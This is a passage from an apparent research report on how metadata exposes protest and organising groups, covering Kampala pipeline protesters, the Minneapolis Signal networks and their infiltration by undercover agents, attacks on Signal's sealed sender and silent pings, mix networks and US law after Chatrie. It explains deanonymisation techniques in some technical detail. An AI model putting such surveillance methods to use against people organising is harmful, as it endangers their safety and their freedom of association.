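In August 2024, the protesters tried a larger action and invited more than 50 people, many of them newcomers whom civil-society organisations had brought in. Police stopped the minibuses a few minutes from the site and arrested 47 people. Some participants suspected a leak from the wider circle, but nobody established how the police knew. An informer, a careless message or a tapped phone could explain it.

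A plan is more likely to leak when more people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 2% chance of giving it away, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 20 people does so is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. For 50 people it is about 64%, and for 300 it is more than 99%. Telling most people only the night before leaves the police less time to act on a leak, though it doesn't change these figures.

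Police arrested 47 people at the first of that month's two demonstrations, on 9 August, and 18 at the second, on 26 August. The network could therefore still bring people onto the street 17 days after police arrested most of those who had set out for the first demonstration.

### What the precautions cost in Kampala

Some of the protesters' precautions made organising harder. Mobile data in Uganda is expensive, so people often switch it off and receive plans too late. One participant rings anyone whose WhatsApp messages are not getting through, which leaves an ordinary call record with the phone company. Most protesters leave their phones at home in case the police seize them. At one protest where many had done so, police stopped the first vehicle, and its passengers could not warn the others. The police then intercepted every vehicle and detained most of the protesters.

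Other precautions affected life outside the protests. Participants moved house often, asked friends to sign their leases, and hid their addresses even from fellow members. "Now I do not know where anyone stays," one told the researchers. Another takes two taxis and about three motorcycle taxis to visit family. Some changed SIM cards every couple of months or registered them in other people's names; one card was in the name of an old man in a friend's village. One participant's father stopped paying university fees because he feared the protests would bring retaliation from the state.

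These precautions may be aimed partly at the wrong threat. One participant changed phones three times after hearing strange noises on the line, which are poor evidence of a tap. Others carried basic phones because they believed nobody could track them. A basic phone does not send its location to advertisers, but the phone company can still see which antenna it uses.

Several participants believed that the regulator made phone companies hand over call records. Nothing in the interviews confirms this or shows that metadata led to an arrest. In the documented cases, protesters were exposed by protesting in public, being questioned by the police or carrying a phone. One protester's phone "had all the information on all our plans" when police seized it during a first arrest. Mbabazi and Jensen conclude that the prospect of arrest or abduction shaped the protesters' habits more than the state's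 technical capabilities did.

The sample probably makes the groups look more resilient than they are. The researcher recruited the 13 participants through existing contacts and their recommendations, so the sample was unlikely to include anyone who quit after a night in jail and cut all ties.

### The Minneapolis networks

In Minneapolis, organisers tried to involve as many people as they could. During the winter of 2025–26, the US government sent thousands of immigration agents to the city and neighbouring St Paul in Operation Metro Surge. The agents often wore masks and drove unmarked SUVs. To track them, residents quickly set up what Police1's *Federal prosecutors charge 15 with impeding agents during Minn. ICE crackdown* calls a "sprawling network of anonymous Signal chats".

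Isaac Sant, an activist and later a defendant, explained the system at a public talk in Seattle in April 2026. The Justice Department's *15 Members of Direct Action Minnesota, a Minneapolis-Based Direct Action Group* quotes the talk at length. Volunteers stood outside the Whipple Building, the agents' base, and photographed the vehicles going in and out. They entered each vehicle's make, model and number plate in a public database, along with where and how often people had seen it. A second database, which the volunteers wiped every night, listed only the plates of vehicles that had left the building that day.

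Elsewhere in the city, "commuters" drove around looking for agents. Each was supposed to have a "co-pilot" on a Signal call to a "dispatcher", who worked from home and checked suspicious plates against the database. People used other chats to pass news from one neighbourhood to the next.

The residents reasoned much as an analyst with location data would. A car that keeps appearing at the Whipple Building probably belongs to an agent, whoever is driving it. Drivers, dispatchers and watchers had to cover a whole city, so the networks needed many volunteers who did not know one another. Each additional member raises the chance of an informer, so a network of that size probably had almost no chance of keeping informers out.

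In January, FBI director Kash Patel said in a podcast interview that federal investigators had begun looking into the Signal groups, according to The Intercept's *How Did the Feds Get Into Anti-ICE Activists’ Signal Messages?* (2026). The announcement did not stop the groups. Prosecutors quote messages sent on 15 May in a chat called "Whipple 3.0", about four months later and well after the government had scaled down the operation. Some members may have left, but there seems to be no public count.

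### Undercover agents in churches and chats

In August 2026, court filings revealed that some of the volunteers were undercover agents from Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), part of the immigration agency ICE. The Intercept's *Secret ICE Agent Tried to “Entice” Minneapolis Activists Into Confrontational Tactics* (2026) uses the filings to reconstruct what happened to the Sunrise Movement, a youth-led climate group that had turned to opposing the crackdown. Agents went to its training session at a church on 13 December. Within nine days, by 22 December, one of them had joined the Signal group planning a protest outside a hotel, without needing any software to get in.

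At a later session in a public library, an agent noted that the group had stressed peaceful protest. The agent then told an organiser privately that he worked in construction and could build things for groups with more "direct-action" protests, and that jail did not bother him. The organiser took his phone number. Kevin Riach, Sant's lawyer, argues that agents were trying "to entice people into discussing or committing crimes". The agent's report is consistent with that, though the organiser apparently did not take up the offer.

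HSI opened a formal investigation, Operation Puppet Master, on 28 January, four days after federal agents killed Alex Pretti, a nurse who had been filming them. *U.S. investigated left-leaning groups during Minnesota immigration crackdown* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes how investigators used number plates to identify people who had attended a protest meeting at a church in the suburb of Roseville. They then searched social media for pictures of them and compiled an "intel work-up". News From The States' *New court filings reveal more details of undercover agents' surveillance* (2026) reports that another filing contained dozens of photographs of cars.

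This is re-identification, but it starts with a car instead of a phone. If the tenants left their phones at home and drove to the church hall, anyone with access to vehicle records could still find out who they were.

Investigators also subpoenaed more than three years of financial records from Sunrise and a communications workers' union, and examined three years of wire transfers by a healthcare workers' union. They called part of this an inquiry into "domestic terrorist financing". Like call records, payment records show who dealt with whom and when, but often not why. Sunrise says it had no notice of the subpoenas and no chance to contest them. Sledge (2026) reports in *Trump Wanted Minnesota 15 Case to Be Another Prairieland* that the search for people funding terrorism was fruitless.

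Prosecutors showed grand jurors a slide that placed 18 organisations in a conspiracy to impede immigration officers. The 18 included the AFL-CIO (the country's largest federation of unions), a state teachers' union and a small bicycle shop. Some of the people later charged belonged to some of the organisations under scrutiny, but a national union federation links huge numbers of people who have no other connection. By mid-August, none of the organisations investigated had been charged.

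HSI told The Intercept that it investigates people and organisations only with "just and legal cause". NOTUS's *The U.S. Surveilled Left-Leaning Groups During Immigration Crackdown in Minnesota* reports that, according to the filings, the spying began before agents had identified any specific criminal basis for it.

Sergio Manancero, a Minneapolis brewery manager whose meeting the agents attended, was fairly relaxed about it. He told Michigan Public's *Churches, libraries and breweries* (2026) that it made sense to check whether people at an open meeting were planning something serious, and that it was almost useful for agents to see that they weren't. An undercover agent can report that everyone at a meeting agreed to stay peaceful, whereas location data shows only that they were there.

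### The indictment of the fifteen

On 16 June 2026, prosecutors announced charges against 15 people they described as members and associates of Direct Action Minnesota, a group with links to antifa. All 15 face a charge of conspiring to impede or injure federal officers. A few also face charges including stalking, threats, assault and destroying government property.

The Justice Department alleges that the group blockaded the Whipple Building on 23 January and 1 March with vehicles, trailers, metal obstacles and home-made shields. It accuses one defendant of hitting an officer's car during a pursuit, another of kicking a dent in a government vehicle, and a third of urging people online to bring guns. If these allegations are true, the right of association does not protect some of what the defendants did.

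Other parts of the case concern conduct much closer to ordinary organising. The indictment cites more than 100 messages from more than a dozen Signal groups, including chats that shared the locations of government vehicles. Such tracking is not necessarily illegal, according to the Times article. Katherine Menendez, the judge in the criminal case, had ruled in the demonstrators' separate civil case that agents could not arrest protesters simply for following them. But an appeals court had blocked her injunction by late January, according to Axios' *Where the Minnesota crisis stands in the courts* (2026).

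The prosecutors also describe the group's precautions, including using Signal and collecting phones before meetings, which helps them portray it as a disciplined conspiracy. A tenants' group that leaves its phones outside the room might therefore protect its discussions but look more suspicious.

Daniel Rosen, the chief federal prosecutor in Minnesota, says his office distinguishes between lawful protest and crime. Aaron Terr of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech organisation, is a critic of the investigation, but he told The Intercept that the government was entirely justified in prosecuting activists who had broken federal law. He objected to investigating people because they shared those activists' broader political goals, which "chills protected speech and association". In August, civil-liberties and conservative legal groups urged the court to order the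 release of documents that might show political targeting, according to MPR News' *Right-leaning groups say MN 15 prosecution violates free speech of anti-ICE activists* (2026).

FOX 9's *Arguments heard over releasing records in federal conspiracy case against MN 15* reports that all 15 defendants have pleaded not guilty. The prosecution has 20 terabytes of evidence and asked for another 90 days to process it, but the judge refused, according to Stern's *Fourteen Anti-ICE Activists Plead Not Guilty* (2026). At a hearing on 27 August, the defence asked for more of the surveillance records. The Dispute Index's *Minnesota 15* (2026) still listed a dispute over records in late October, and the case does not appear to have reached trial by early December.

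Other prosecutions from the same operation have gone badly for the government. On 2 December, O'Neal (2026) reported in *All 16 ICE assault cases touted by former AG Pam Bondi* that 16 assault cases were set for dismissal. These appear to be separate from the case against the fifteen, so they give little indication of how it will end.

### How investigators got the messages

When the indictment appeared, nobody outside the government knew how investigators had read so many encrypted messages. The Intercept suspected in June that investigators had access to some defendants' phones. After the August filings, Unicorn Riot's *Seven of the Minnesota 15 Defendants Speak on Indictments* concluded that much, and perhaps all, of the material had come from undercover agents in the groups.

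Both explanations are probably partly right. An agent in a group chat can copy everything posted there. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the agent is one of the intended readers. But the agent cannot see private messages between two other members or tell that they have called each other. The indictment cites private Signal messages and "approximately 20 connected Signal calls" between two defendants. Investigators most likely got these from a participant's phone or from somebody who chose to cooperate.

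The record of those 20 calls is the clearest example of communications metadata being used in the case, and it seems to have come from a device, not from a broker or a phone company. Signal keeps very little metadata, but members' phones store a call history, and disappearing messages do not erase it.

After a crowd-control munition hit Sant in the face, he posted a photograph of his injuries to a Signal group. Unicorn Riot reports that investigators also ran the photograph through Clearview, a facial recognition service, to build a dossier on him.

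ICE was paying for Webloc during these months, so its investigators could have searched for phones outside the Whipple Building or at the Roseville church. Journalists covering the filings have not reported such a search. That is weak evidence that none took place, because the released documents are a small part of the total and location searches can be missing from police files. But the documents show that the agency still sent people to sit in meetings and take notes, much as the Army did in the 1960s, even though it had access to modern software.

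### After exposure

The defendants seem to have gained some support because of the infiltration. Sledge reports that unions and other mainstream groups had been wary of the fifteen, many of whom call themselves anarchists. Powerful unions raised money for the defence after learning that agents had spied on them too. A coalition of dozens of Minnesota groups declared that it would not be intimidated.

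Some models of repression predict this kind of backlash, and it depended on publicity. Agents had attended meetings for eight months without provoking a response, because nobody could prove they were there. The reaction came once a defence lawyer put their reports on the public record. If the government had searched a location database instead and charged nobody, there might have been no court case to reveal the search.

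Publicity does not always bring support, however. After the 2025 shooting outside the immigration detention centre in Alvarado, Texas, mainstream groups largely kept away from the defendants. The accusation there was far more serious than in Minnesota, where the unions also had their own grievance.

The effect on trust is harder to determine. One person told Michigan Public that they hoped people could "resist the kind of suspicion that this is likely to generate". Aru Shiney-Ajay, Sunrise's executive director, said the group had long assumed that agents might be present and had trained people to calm things down at protests. A group that plans for infiltrators may be less shaken when it finds one. But public declarations of defiance come from leaders, and they would not show whether volunteers quietly left chats in August.

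The table applies the survival test to the three bodies of evidence that are detailed enough for it.

| | UN study's participants | Ugandan pipeline groups | Minneapolis networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exposed them | Many kinds of surveillance, often unidentified | Public protest, arrests and seized phones; possibly informers | Undercover agents; probably at least one phone |
| Can they form? | Little evidence, since most accounts concern existing groups | Yes, from student friendships | Yes, quickly and across the city |
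| Can they recruit strangers? | With difficulty | Rarely; the largest attempt ended in 47 arrests | Yes, but agents joined in the same way |
| Can they coordinate? | Yes, with more effort and expense | Yes, though police often intercept them | Yes, until at least May 2026 |
| Can they keep trusting one another? | Often not | Mostly, while hiding some things from one another | Unknown for ordinary members |
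| Can they carry on after exposure? | Some do, while others split, soften their work or quit | Yes; they protested again 17 days later | Allies rallied to the defendants, but the fate of the chats is unclear |

The Ugandan groups went partly underground and stayed small, while the Minneapolis networks grew large by letting in strangers, some of whom were agents. A dozen tenants in the same building could easily share plans in person, as the Ugandans did, but they could not count on the support that the Minneapolis defendants received. If one of them lost a lease after the landlord studied the call records, there would probably be no indictment or court filing to explain why, and no union would have a reason to raise money for that tenant.

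## How well technical protections hide who talks to whom

The tenants could keep most of their conversations out of the phone company's call records by moving them to an encrypted messaging app. But several companies would still help deliver the messages, and each could see different information.

### One message to a group chat

Suppose one of the twelve posts "Tuesday at seven, flat 2" in the group chat.

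1. The sender's phone encrypts the message and keeps a readable copy, along with the time and the list of members.
2. The phone company, or the broadband provider if the phone is on Wi-Fi, carries the encrypted data to the app's server. It can see which customer sent data, when, how much and to which server, which usually gives away the app. A phone company also knows roughly where the phone is. Neither company can see whom the message is for.
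3. The app's server passes the message to the other eleven accounts. The company that runs the server can see those accounts, the time and the internet address that the message came from. With most apps, it can also see which account sent it.
4. If a recipient's phone is asleep, the server asks a notification service to wake the app. Apple runs this service for iPhones and Google for most Android phones, so one of them can see which device has something waiting in which app. The request need not include the sender's name or any text.
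5. Each recipient's phone decrypts the message, stores it and automatically returns a delivery receipt through the same server.

The app company is therefore in the best position to map the group's social graph. A phone company would find this harder. It might notice one phone in the building send a little data and eleven others receive some a moment later. This could easily be a coincidence if it happened once, but a hundred repetitions would be hard to explain that way.

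### What WhatsApp and Signal know

WhatsApp and Signal encrypt message content with the same protocol but handle other data differently. *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues, 2025) points out that WhatsApp's design still allows the company to work out its users' social graph from the pattern of their messages. With the user's permission, the app also uploads the phone's address book to find out which contacts have accounts.

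Signal, which a non-profit runs, keeps no record of its users' contacts, conversations, groups or locations, according to *Technology preview* (jlund, 2018), a post on its blog. Signal's *Government Requests* page lists eight legal demands since 2016. One was a 2021 grand jury subpoena from California for a user's name, address, correspondence, contacts, groups and calls. Signal could supply only the time the account was created and the date it last connected.

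Prosecutors have since learned to ask for just those two facts, as in a subpoena for 37 phone numbers that Signal (2026) published in March 2026. Seven of the numbers had no account and Signal had nothing from the relevant period for another 24, so it handed over data on six. A subpoena from October 2026 covered four numbers, only one of which had an account, according to *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (2026). Its standard instructions, apparently written for banks, also asked for images of cheques.

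Even two dates can reveal something about a group. If nine of the twelve tenants opened their accounts in the same week, an investigator could guess that something began that week. The subpoenas also show only what Signal had kept, not what its servers could record if a government forced the company to start logging or an intruder did so secretly.

The encryption itself is very strong. In November 2026, Google DeepMind published computer-checked proofs that Signal's one-to-one chats are secure even against an attacker who controls the network and the servers. The proofs do not cover group chats or Signal's feature for hiding who sent a message.

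### Sealed sender and the timing of replies

That feature, called sealed sender, works like a letter with no return address. jlund's post describes the steps:

1. From time to time, the sender's phone obtains a short-lived certificate from Signal that vouches for the sender's identity.
2. The phone encrypts the message as usual, then wraps the message and the certificate in a second layer of encryption that only the recipient can open.
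3. It connects to the server without logging in and hands over the package with a delivery token, a code that the recipient's contacts hold. The token keeps out most spam.
4. The recipient's phone opens the outer layer, checks the certificate and shows who wrote the message.

Signal's sealed sender feature is designed to hide who sent a message from the server, which needs to know only where to deliver it. When Signal introduced the feature, it acknowledged that timing and IP addresses could still reveal the sender.

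*Improving Signal's Sealed Sender* (Martiny, Kaptchuk and colleagues, 2021) showed that message timing can seriously undermine efforts to hide who talks to whom. If Ana writes to Ben, his phone automatically sends her a receipt. In the paper's measurements, half of all receipts arrived within 1.48 seconds. Both the message and the receipt hide their sender, but anyone watching the server sees one go to Ben and the other go to Ana a moment later.

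To find out who is writing to Ben, the observer adds one point to every account that receives something in a short window after each message to Ben. The observer then picks the same number of windows at random and subtracts one point from every account that receives something in those. Accounts that are simply popular gain and lose points about equally often, while the score of Ana, who is writing to Ben, keeps rising.

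The researchers simulated a million users who received 800 messages in each one-second window, so a stranger to Ben had a 0.08% chance of appearing in any one window. The expected number of strangers appearing in two windows by chance is 1,000,000 × 0.0008² = 0.64, and in three windows it is about 0.0005. Repeated meetings are easy to spot in location data for the same reason. When only Ana was writing to Ben, the simulated attack identified her within five messages. The hardest case, with six people writing to Ben, took about 60 windows, half of them random.

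A larger crowd of users barely helps. The paper proves that after *n* windows of each kind, the chance that Ana outranks every stranger is at least

1 − *m* / e^(*n*(*t* − *r*)²/4),

where *m* is the number of users, *t* is the chance that Ana receives something in a window after a message to Ben, and *r* is the chance in a random window. If *t* is almost 1, *r* is almost 0 and there are a million users, the attack is at least 99% certain to succeed after 74 windows. This guarantee is far more cautious than the simulation, but it shows that doubling the number of users would protect Ana for only about three more windows.

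Delaying the receipts does not help much either. In a simulation with 500,000 users, delaying receipts by up to an hour raised the required number of messages to only about 60, which the tenants might send in a week.

Only someone who can watch Signal's servers could carry out the attack, and Martiny and colleagues do not believe that Signal or anyone else was doing so. They had no real traffic to test it on. They proposed a fix in which people reply to disposable mailboxes instead of permanent accounts, and estimated that the extra computing would cost Signal about $40 a month. Signal acknowledged their report.

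Their analysis covered conversations between two people, and *Poster: No safety in numbers* (2023) extends the attack to whole groups. Groups may be even easier to spot, since every message to the tenants' chat goes from one of its twelve accounts to the other eleven at almost the same moment.

### Silent pings and number lookups

Some attacks require only a phone number, so a landlord could attempt them without access to Signal's servers. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Gegenhuber, Günther and colleagues sent WhatsApp and Signal accounts an emoji reaction to a nonexistent message. The recipient's phone displayed nothing, but it still returned a delivery receipt, which users of these apps cannot turn off.

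The speed of the receipt showed what the phone was doing. An iPhone took about two seconds to respond with its screen off, one second with the screen on, and a third of a second with WhatsApp open. Linked computers responded separately. In one trial, researchers monitored a consenting team member's trip to work. The receipts showed a home computer going offline at 19:28, the phone switching from Wi-Fi to mobile data, a call on the way, and the phone rejoining Wi-Fi at the office at 19:45. The method did not work on Threema, another encrypted app, which returns receipts only for ordinary messages.

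These silent pings reveal when people are active but not whom they contact. A landlord with every tenant's number could look for phones that regularly become active at the same time, but the researchers did not test whether this would identify a group.

WhatsApp and Signal have been slow to fix the problem. The researchers reported it to both companies in September 2024, and in December 2025 heise's *WhatsApp and Signal* reported that a tool for monitoring WhatsApp users in this way was publicly available. WhatsApp has a setting that blocks unknown accounts once they send too many messages, but the company would not tell heise what the limit is. Signal users have a better defence, because they can stop people from finding them by phone number and share a username instead. Signal also limits silent pings to one every two seconds, according to heise's *What WhatsApp and Signal reveal, despite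 encryption*. In May 2026, Gegenhuber's *Democratizing Measurement of Critical Mobile Infrastructure* reported that WhatsApp was still working on the reports and that Signal's developers were still discussing countermeasures.

WhatsApp did fix a related weakness. Like most messengers, it lets users check whether a phone number has an account. Gegenhuber and colleagues generated 63 billion plausible mobile numbers and looked them up from a single university server, at more than 100 million an hour. At that rate, the whole list would take less than four weeks. They found 3.5 billion accounts and could download a profile picture and a line of text about the owner for many of them. Some of the accounts were in China, Myanmar and North Korea, where WhatsApp is banned and just having an account can be dangerous.

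The company has since limited how many different accounts one user can look up, and the researchers confirmed that the limits were working by early October 2025. These limits prevent anyone from cataloguing users worldwide, but someone checking the phone numbers of 60 adults in one building looks much like an ordinary user with a new phone.

### Mix networks and the price of anonymity

Timing attacks work because messaging apps deliver everything as fast as they can. A mix network is deliberately slower. Each of its servers, called mixes, waits until it has messages from a certain number of people, then shuffles them and sends them all out at once. An observer can still see who sent and who received messages, but can't easily match senders to recipients.

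Repetition weakens this protection too. If Ana writes only to Ben, Ben will be among the recipients of every batch that Ana contributes to, and eventually he will be the only person who is. The usual remedy is cover traffic, dummy messages that phones send so that the real ones don't stand out. If Ana's phone sends something every minute, day and night, an observer learns nothing from a message sent at 7.04.

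Das, Meiser and colleagues (2017) proved in *Anonymity Trilemma* that a network can have at most two of three properties: strong anonymity, low delay and low use of bandwidth. Strong anonymity therefore requires either delaying messages or using extra bandwidth to send dummy ones. The proof concerns an observer who can watch all the traffic on the network but cannot read or alter it.

In the simplest version, *N* users take turns, so that one of them sends a real message in each round. Every message must arrive within *ℓ* rounds, and each user sends an average of *β* dummy messages per round. The observer has to decide which of two users sent a particular message. The observer's advantage, δ, is 0 if guessing is the best option and 1 if the answer is always clear. The bound is

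δ ≥ 1 − *ℓ*(1 + *βN*) / (*N* − 1),

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. The reason is that a message arriving now must have left during the last *ℓ* rounds. Users sent at most *ℓ*(1 + *βN*) messages in that time, counting both real ones and dummies, so at most that many people could have sent it. If one of the two suspects sent nothing, it must have been the other.

For the twelve tenants, with rounds of ten minutes, the bound works out as follows.

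| Longest delay | Dummy messages per round, whole group | Observer's advantage is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0 | 0.91 |
| 20 minutes | 1 | 0.64 |
| 1 hour | 1 | 0 |
| 1 hour 50 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| 10 minutes | 10 | 0 |

A zero means only that strong anonymity becomes possible. The system would still have to be well designed, and the observer would still know that the sender was one of twelve people.

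Tor, the best-known anonymity network, sends internet traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers. According to the project page for the *Anonymity Trilemma*, Tor's designers chose to keep both delay and bandwidth low. Tor therefore cannot offer strong anonymity against somebody who can watch both ends of the chain, but it hides a user's internet address from the app company.

The original proof did not cover systems whose users cooperate to hide one another's messages. Das, Meiser and colleagues (2020), in *Comprehensive Anonymity Trilemma*, found that such systems can beat the first bound but still cannot have all three properties. The overhead also depends on what a system is designed to hide. *SoK on Performance Bounds in Anonymous Communication* (2020) compares the trilemma with three other results and finds that two of them set more demanding privacy goals, which require even more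 bandwidth.

Sending dummy messages to hide who talks to whom guards against an opponent that can watch a whole network, and most small groups have little need for that. A landlord cannot watch a whole network, and an intelligence agency that can would probably find it easier to send somebody to the meeting. Dummy messages also use mobile data, which the pipeline protesters in Kampala switch off because they can't afford it, so an app that sent them all day would be useless to these protesters.

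### Messages that pass from phone to phone

In mesh messaging, each phone uses Bluetooth to pass messages to others nearby, which pass them on until they reach the recipient. No phone company or central server carries the messages, so phone companies have no record of them, and the system works even when a government has shut down the internet. Perry, Spang and colleagues (2022) report in *Strong Anonymity for Mesh Messaging* that protesters in Hong Kong, India, Iran, Nigeria, Thailand and the United States have tried mesh apps such as FireChat and Bridgefy.

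In 2020, cryptographers showed that an attacker could impersonate users of the messaging app Bridgefy, read their private messages, map who was in contact with whom, and shut down the network with one malicious message. Bridgefy then adopted Signal's encryption protocol, but in 2022 researchers found that attackers could still track users, and could still read some private messages by exploiting a flaw in how the app used the protocol.

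These were flaws in one app, but any mesh has a more basic weakness. Its radio signals reach everyone nearby, including a police officer with a receiver, and strangers' phones carry the messages. Perry and colleagues designed a mesh to keep senders and recipients anonymous even from a government. In their models of a crowd, it could support 200 people each sending a message every 30 seconds under very pessimistic assumptions about how tightly people are packed. Under more realistic assumptions, it could support more than 3,000 people each sending a message every minute. A real crowd, with people moving and phones that are cheap or out of battery, might do worse. *Distributed Intelligent Ad Hoc Routing Agents for Communication at Protests* (2026) addresses the separate problem of routing messages through such a crowd.

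A mesh network is of little use to a group of twelve. Bluetooth usually reaches no more than a few dozen metres, so members across town would need an unbroken chain of other people's phones between them. A mesh might work within one building, but anyone close enough to use it could also talk in person.

### Twelve people to hide among

An anonymity system hides each user among its other users, but an observer usually knows something that shrinks this anonymity set. Even on a network with a million users, a landlord who reads an anonymous post about a broken lift in one of his buildings can rule out everyone who doesn't live there.

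An author in a small group can also be identified after fewer posts. Suppose that the tenants post through a perfect mix network without cover traffic, that each member is online half the time, and that an observer can see who was online whenever a post appeared. Each post then rules out about half of the remaining innocent members. After four posts by the same tenant, fewer than one of the eleven others would still be under suspicion on average. In a movement of 10,000 people, this would take fourteen posts. The much larger group allows only ten more posts, but that might be enough for a short campaign.

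Protective tools can also attract attention where few people use them. If the only twelve households on a street using an anonymity network are all in one building, the phone company can see that something links them. A popular app with moderate protection may therefore be safer for a small group than an obscure one with excellent protection.

Organisers often choose apps for reasons other than how well they hide who talks to whom. *Collective Information Security in Large-Scale Urban Protests* (2021), based on interviews with protesters in Hong Kong, found that they relied heavily on Telegram and WhatsApp. The protesters wanted both large public groups and small private ones, and features such as polls and live location sharing. Telegram does not use end-to-end encryption by default.

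### Ways around encryption

An observer with location data can often identify a group's members without any data from its messaging app. For example, encrypting a tenants' group chat does not hide the fact that the members' phones were together in a church hall.

Encryption also can't protect a group from a member who shouldn't be there. The FBI's inquiry into the Minneapolis chats began when Cam Higby, a right-wing activist and self-described independent journalist, announced that he had joined them under cover, according to Straight Arrow News' *Free speech groups push back as FBI investigates Signal protest chats*. Protesters in Hong Kong guarded against infiltrators by getting to know new members offline before adding them to a group. That works, but it takes a long time and makes strangers harder to recruit.

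Police can learn as much from a seized phone as from an informer, at least about events up to the day of the seizure. The Hong Kong protesters tracked one another's movements so that, if the police arrested someone, the others could quickly remove the group chat from that person's phone and arrange legal help. This protected the content of their messages, but sharing live locations created another record of who was with whom.

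In 2026 campaigners began to warn that AI assistants could expose encrypted messages. These assistants can now operate a phone or computer for its owner, and many do so by reading the screen, where messages appear already decrypted. Fight for the Future (2026), a digital-rights group, argues that most of them save everything they read and upload it to the cloud, generally with no way to exclude an app. The AI company might then be able to read it, as could anyone who hacks or subpoenas the company.

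The group's statement is a call for a campaign and gives no measurements to support the word "most". Assistants differ in what they send to the cloud and how long they keep it. But the danger exists whatever the exact share, because a single member's assistant can copy the whole group's conversation. If each of the twelve tenants had a 20% chance of using one that uploads the screen, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93%. The copy would include names and times as well as messages, so the records that Signal avoids keeping could end up on another company's servers.

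The tenants could agree not to use such assistants on the phones they use for the chat, but they could not check whether everyone complied. None of the messaging tools in this table protects against an informer, a seized phone or a member's assistant.

| Protection | What it hides | From whom | What remains visible | Cost to a volunteer group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encrypted messenger | Message content | Phone company and app company | Who writes to whom and when, to the app company | Almost none, since most people already have one |
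| Signal with sealed sender | Also the sender's account, and stored contacts and groups | Signal, and anyone who demands its records | Recipients, timing and internet addresses as messages pass through; two dates afterwards | Persuading everyone to switch |
| Signal username, with number search turned off | The link between a phone number and an account | Strangers, or a landlord with a list of numbers | Everything that Signal's servers can see | A few minutes each, and new members are harder to add |
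| Tor | The user's internet address | App company | Timing, the phone's location, and the use of Tor itself | Slower connections and some technical help |
| Mix network with cover traffic | Who writes to whom | Somebody watching the whole network | Who uses the network, and where their phones are | Long delays or heavy use of data and battery |
| Mesh app | Message traffic | Phone company and app company | Radio signals, to anyone nearby | Everyone must install it, and it needs a crowd |
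| Meeting in person without phones | The conversation and the phones' presence | Anyone relying on phone or app records | Cars, cameras and witnesses | Members' evenings, and the loss of those who live too far away |

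## Legal and contractual limits on obtaining and analysing metadata

However careful the tenants are, phone companies, app companies and data brokers will hold some record of their contacts. The rules on who else may obtain it differ for landlords and the police. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches, restrains only the government. A landlord who tricks a phone company into releasing a tenant's call records commits a federal crime, but the United States has no general privacy law to stop a broker from selling the landlord location data.

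### The third-party doctrine

Under the third-party doctrine, people who give information to a company lose constitutional protection for it if the company passes it to the government. The doctrine comes from two Supreme Court cases. United States v. Miller (1976) concerned a bank customer's cheques and deposit slips, and Smith v. Maryland (1979) concerned the numbers dialled from a landline. In both, the Court reasoned that the customer had handed over the information voluntarily and accepted the risk that the company would share it.

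Carpenter v. United States (2018) made the first large exception to the third-party doctrine. Police investigating a series of robberies ordered a suspect's phone company to hand over seven days of records showing which antennas his phone had used. The Court held that this was a search and generally required a warrant. It declined to apply the doctrine because a log of someone's movements reveals far more than a list of dialled numbers, and because people don't really choose to share a log that their phone creates whenever it connects to the network. The Court did not decide whether police needed a warrant for less than a week of data, or for data on everyone near a particular place.

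### Chatrie v. United States

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) settled most of what Carpenter had left open. In May 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Police knew little about him except that he had come from the corner of a neighbouring church, apparently talking on a phone. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to supply data on the phones inside a boundary, and Google responded in three steps:

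1. Google gave the police unnamed location data for every phone it had recorded within 150 metres of the credit union in the hour around the robbery. There were 19 users.
2. The police chose nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, both inside and outside the boundary.
3. The police chose three of the nine, and Google named them. One was Okello Chatrie, who later pleaded guilty.

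The data came from Location History, a Google service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. It could also estimate which floor the phone was on, so it might have distinguished the tenants' meetings in the ground-floor flat from evenings at home upstairs.

On 29 June 2026, the Court ruled by six votes to three that the police had carried out a search. The government had argued that two hours of data was too little to count as one. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the six, replied that two hours could reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or attendance at a political rally, and that the police could pick those hours from a record of everything the person had done. The government also argued that Location History was optional. Kagan answered that Google had repeatedly urged people to turn it on, and that almost everything people do on a smartphone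 requires them to opt in to something. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search, but because he considered the data Chatrie's own "papers or effects", which the Fourth Amendment protects by name.

Justice Samuel Alito's dissent compared Chatrie to a traveller who lets a travel agency keep a record of his trips in return for advice. In Alito's view, the traveller could not have objected if a grand jury had demanded the agency's records. Alito also thought the decision pointless, since officers who rely in good faith on an invalid warrant can usually still use the evidence. Besides, Google had moved Location History onto users' own devices in 2025 and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) agrees that Chatrie himself will probably gain nothing, but points out that many other apps still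 collect location data, including that of Starbucks, whose privacy notice sets no specific limit on how long the company may keep it.

The Court left the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court in the case, to decide whether the warrant was valid at each step. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have ruled at least the second and third steps invalid because the warrant let officers choose whom to look at more closely. The officers had first asked for the full data on all 19 users and narrowed their request only because Google insisted.

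After Chatrie, police normally need a warrant to make an app company tell them who was at Tuesday's tenants' meeting in the church hall, and a judge should refuse one because holding a meeting is not a crime. The tenants would be less protected if a crime happened nearby. In Chatrie, the boundary drawn around the credit union also included a church. If somebody slashed the landlord's tyres outside the hall during a meeting, a similar warrant could give police a list that included all twelve tenants, and nobody yet knows whether the courts would uphold it.

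### Call records and contact lists

Chatrie did not overrule Smith. The majority again distinguished location data from "telephone numbers and bank records", so the records that map a group most directly remain among the least protected. The table shows the usual legal position in the United States, excluding emergencies.

| Record | What police need to get it |
|---|---|
| Location history held by a phone or app company | A warrant |
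| Numbers a phone has called, with times | A subpoena, which needs no judge's approval |
| A messaging company's log of who wrote to whom | A court order, which requires less evidence than a warrant |
| Contacts stored on a phone | A warrant, even after an arrest |
| Contacts stored in an online account | Unsettled, but the reasoning in Chatrie points towards a warrant |

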